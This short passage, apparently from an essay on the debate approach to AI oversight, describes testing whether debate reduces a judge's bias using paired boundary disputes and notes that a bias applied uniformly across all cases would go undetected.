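Irving and colleagues suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are known to be biased, and checking whether longer debates reduce the bias. Suppose Orr rules on pairs of boundary disputes that are identical except for which side his friend is on. If he rules consistently on more of the pairs after hearing a debate, debate has reduced his favouritism, and we can learn this without knowing the just answer. But the test would not detect it if he gave too little weight to thirty years of labour in every case.
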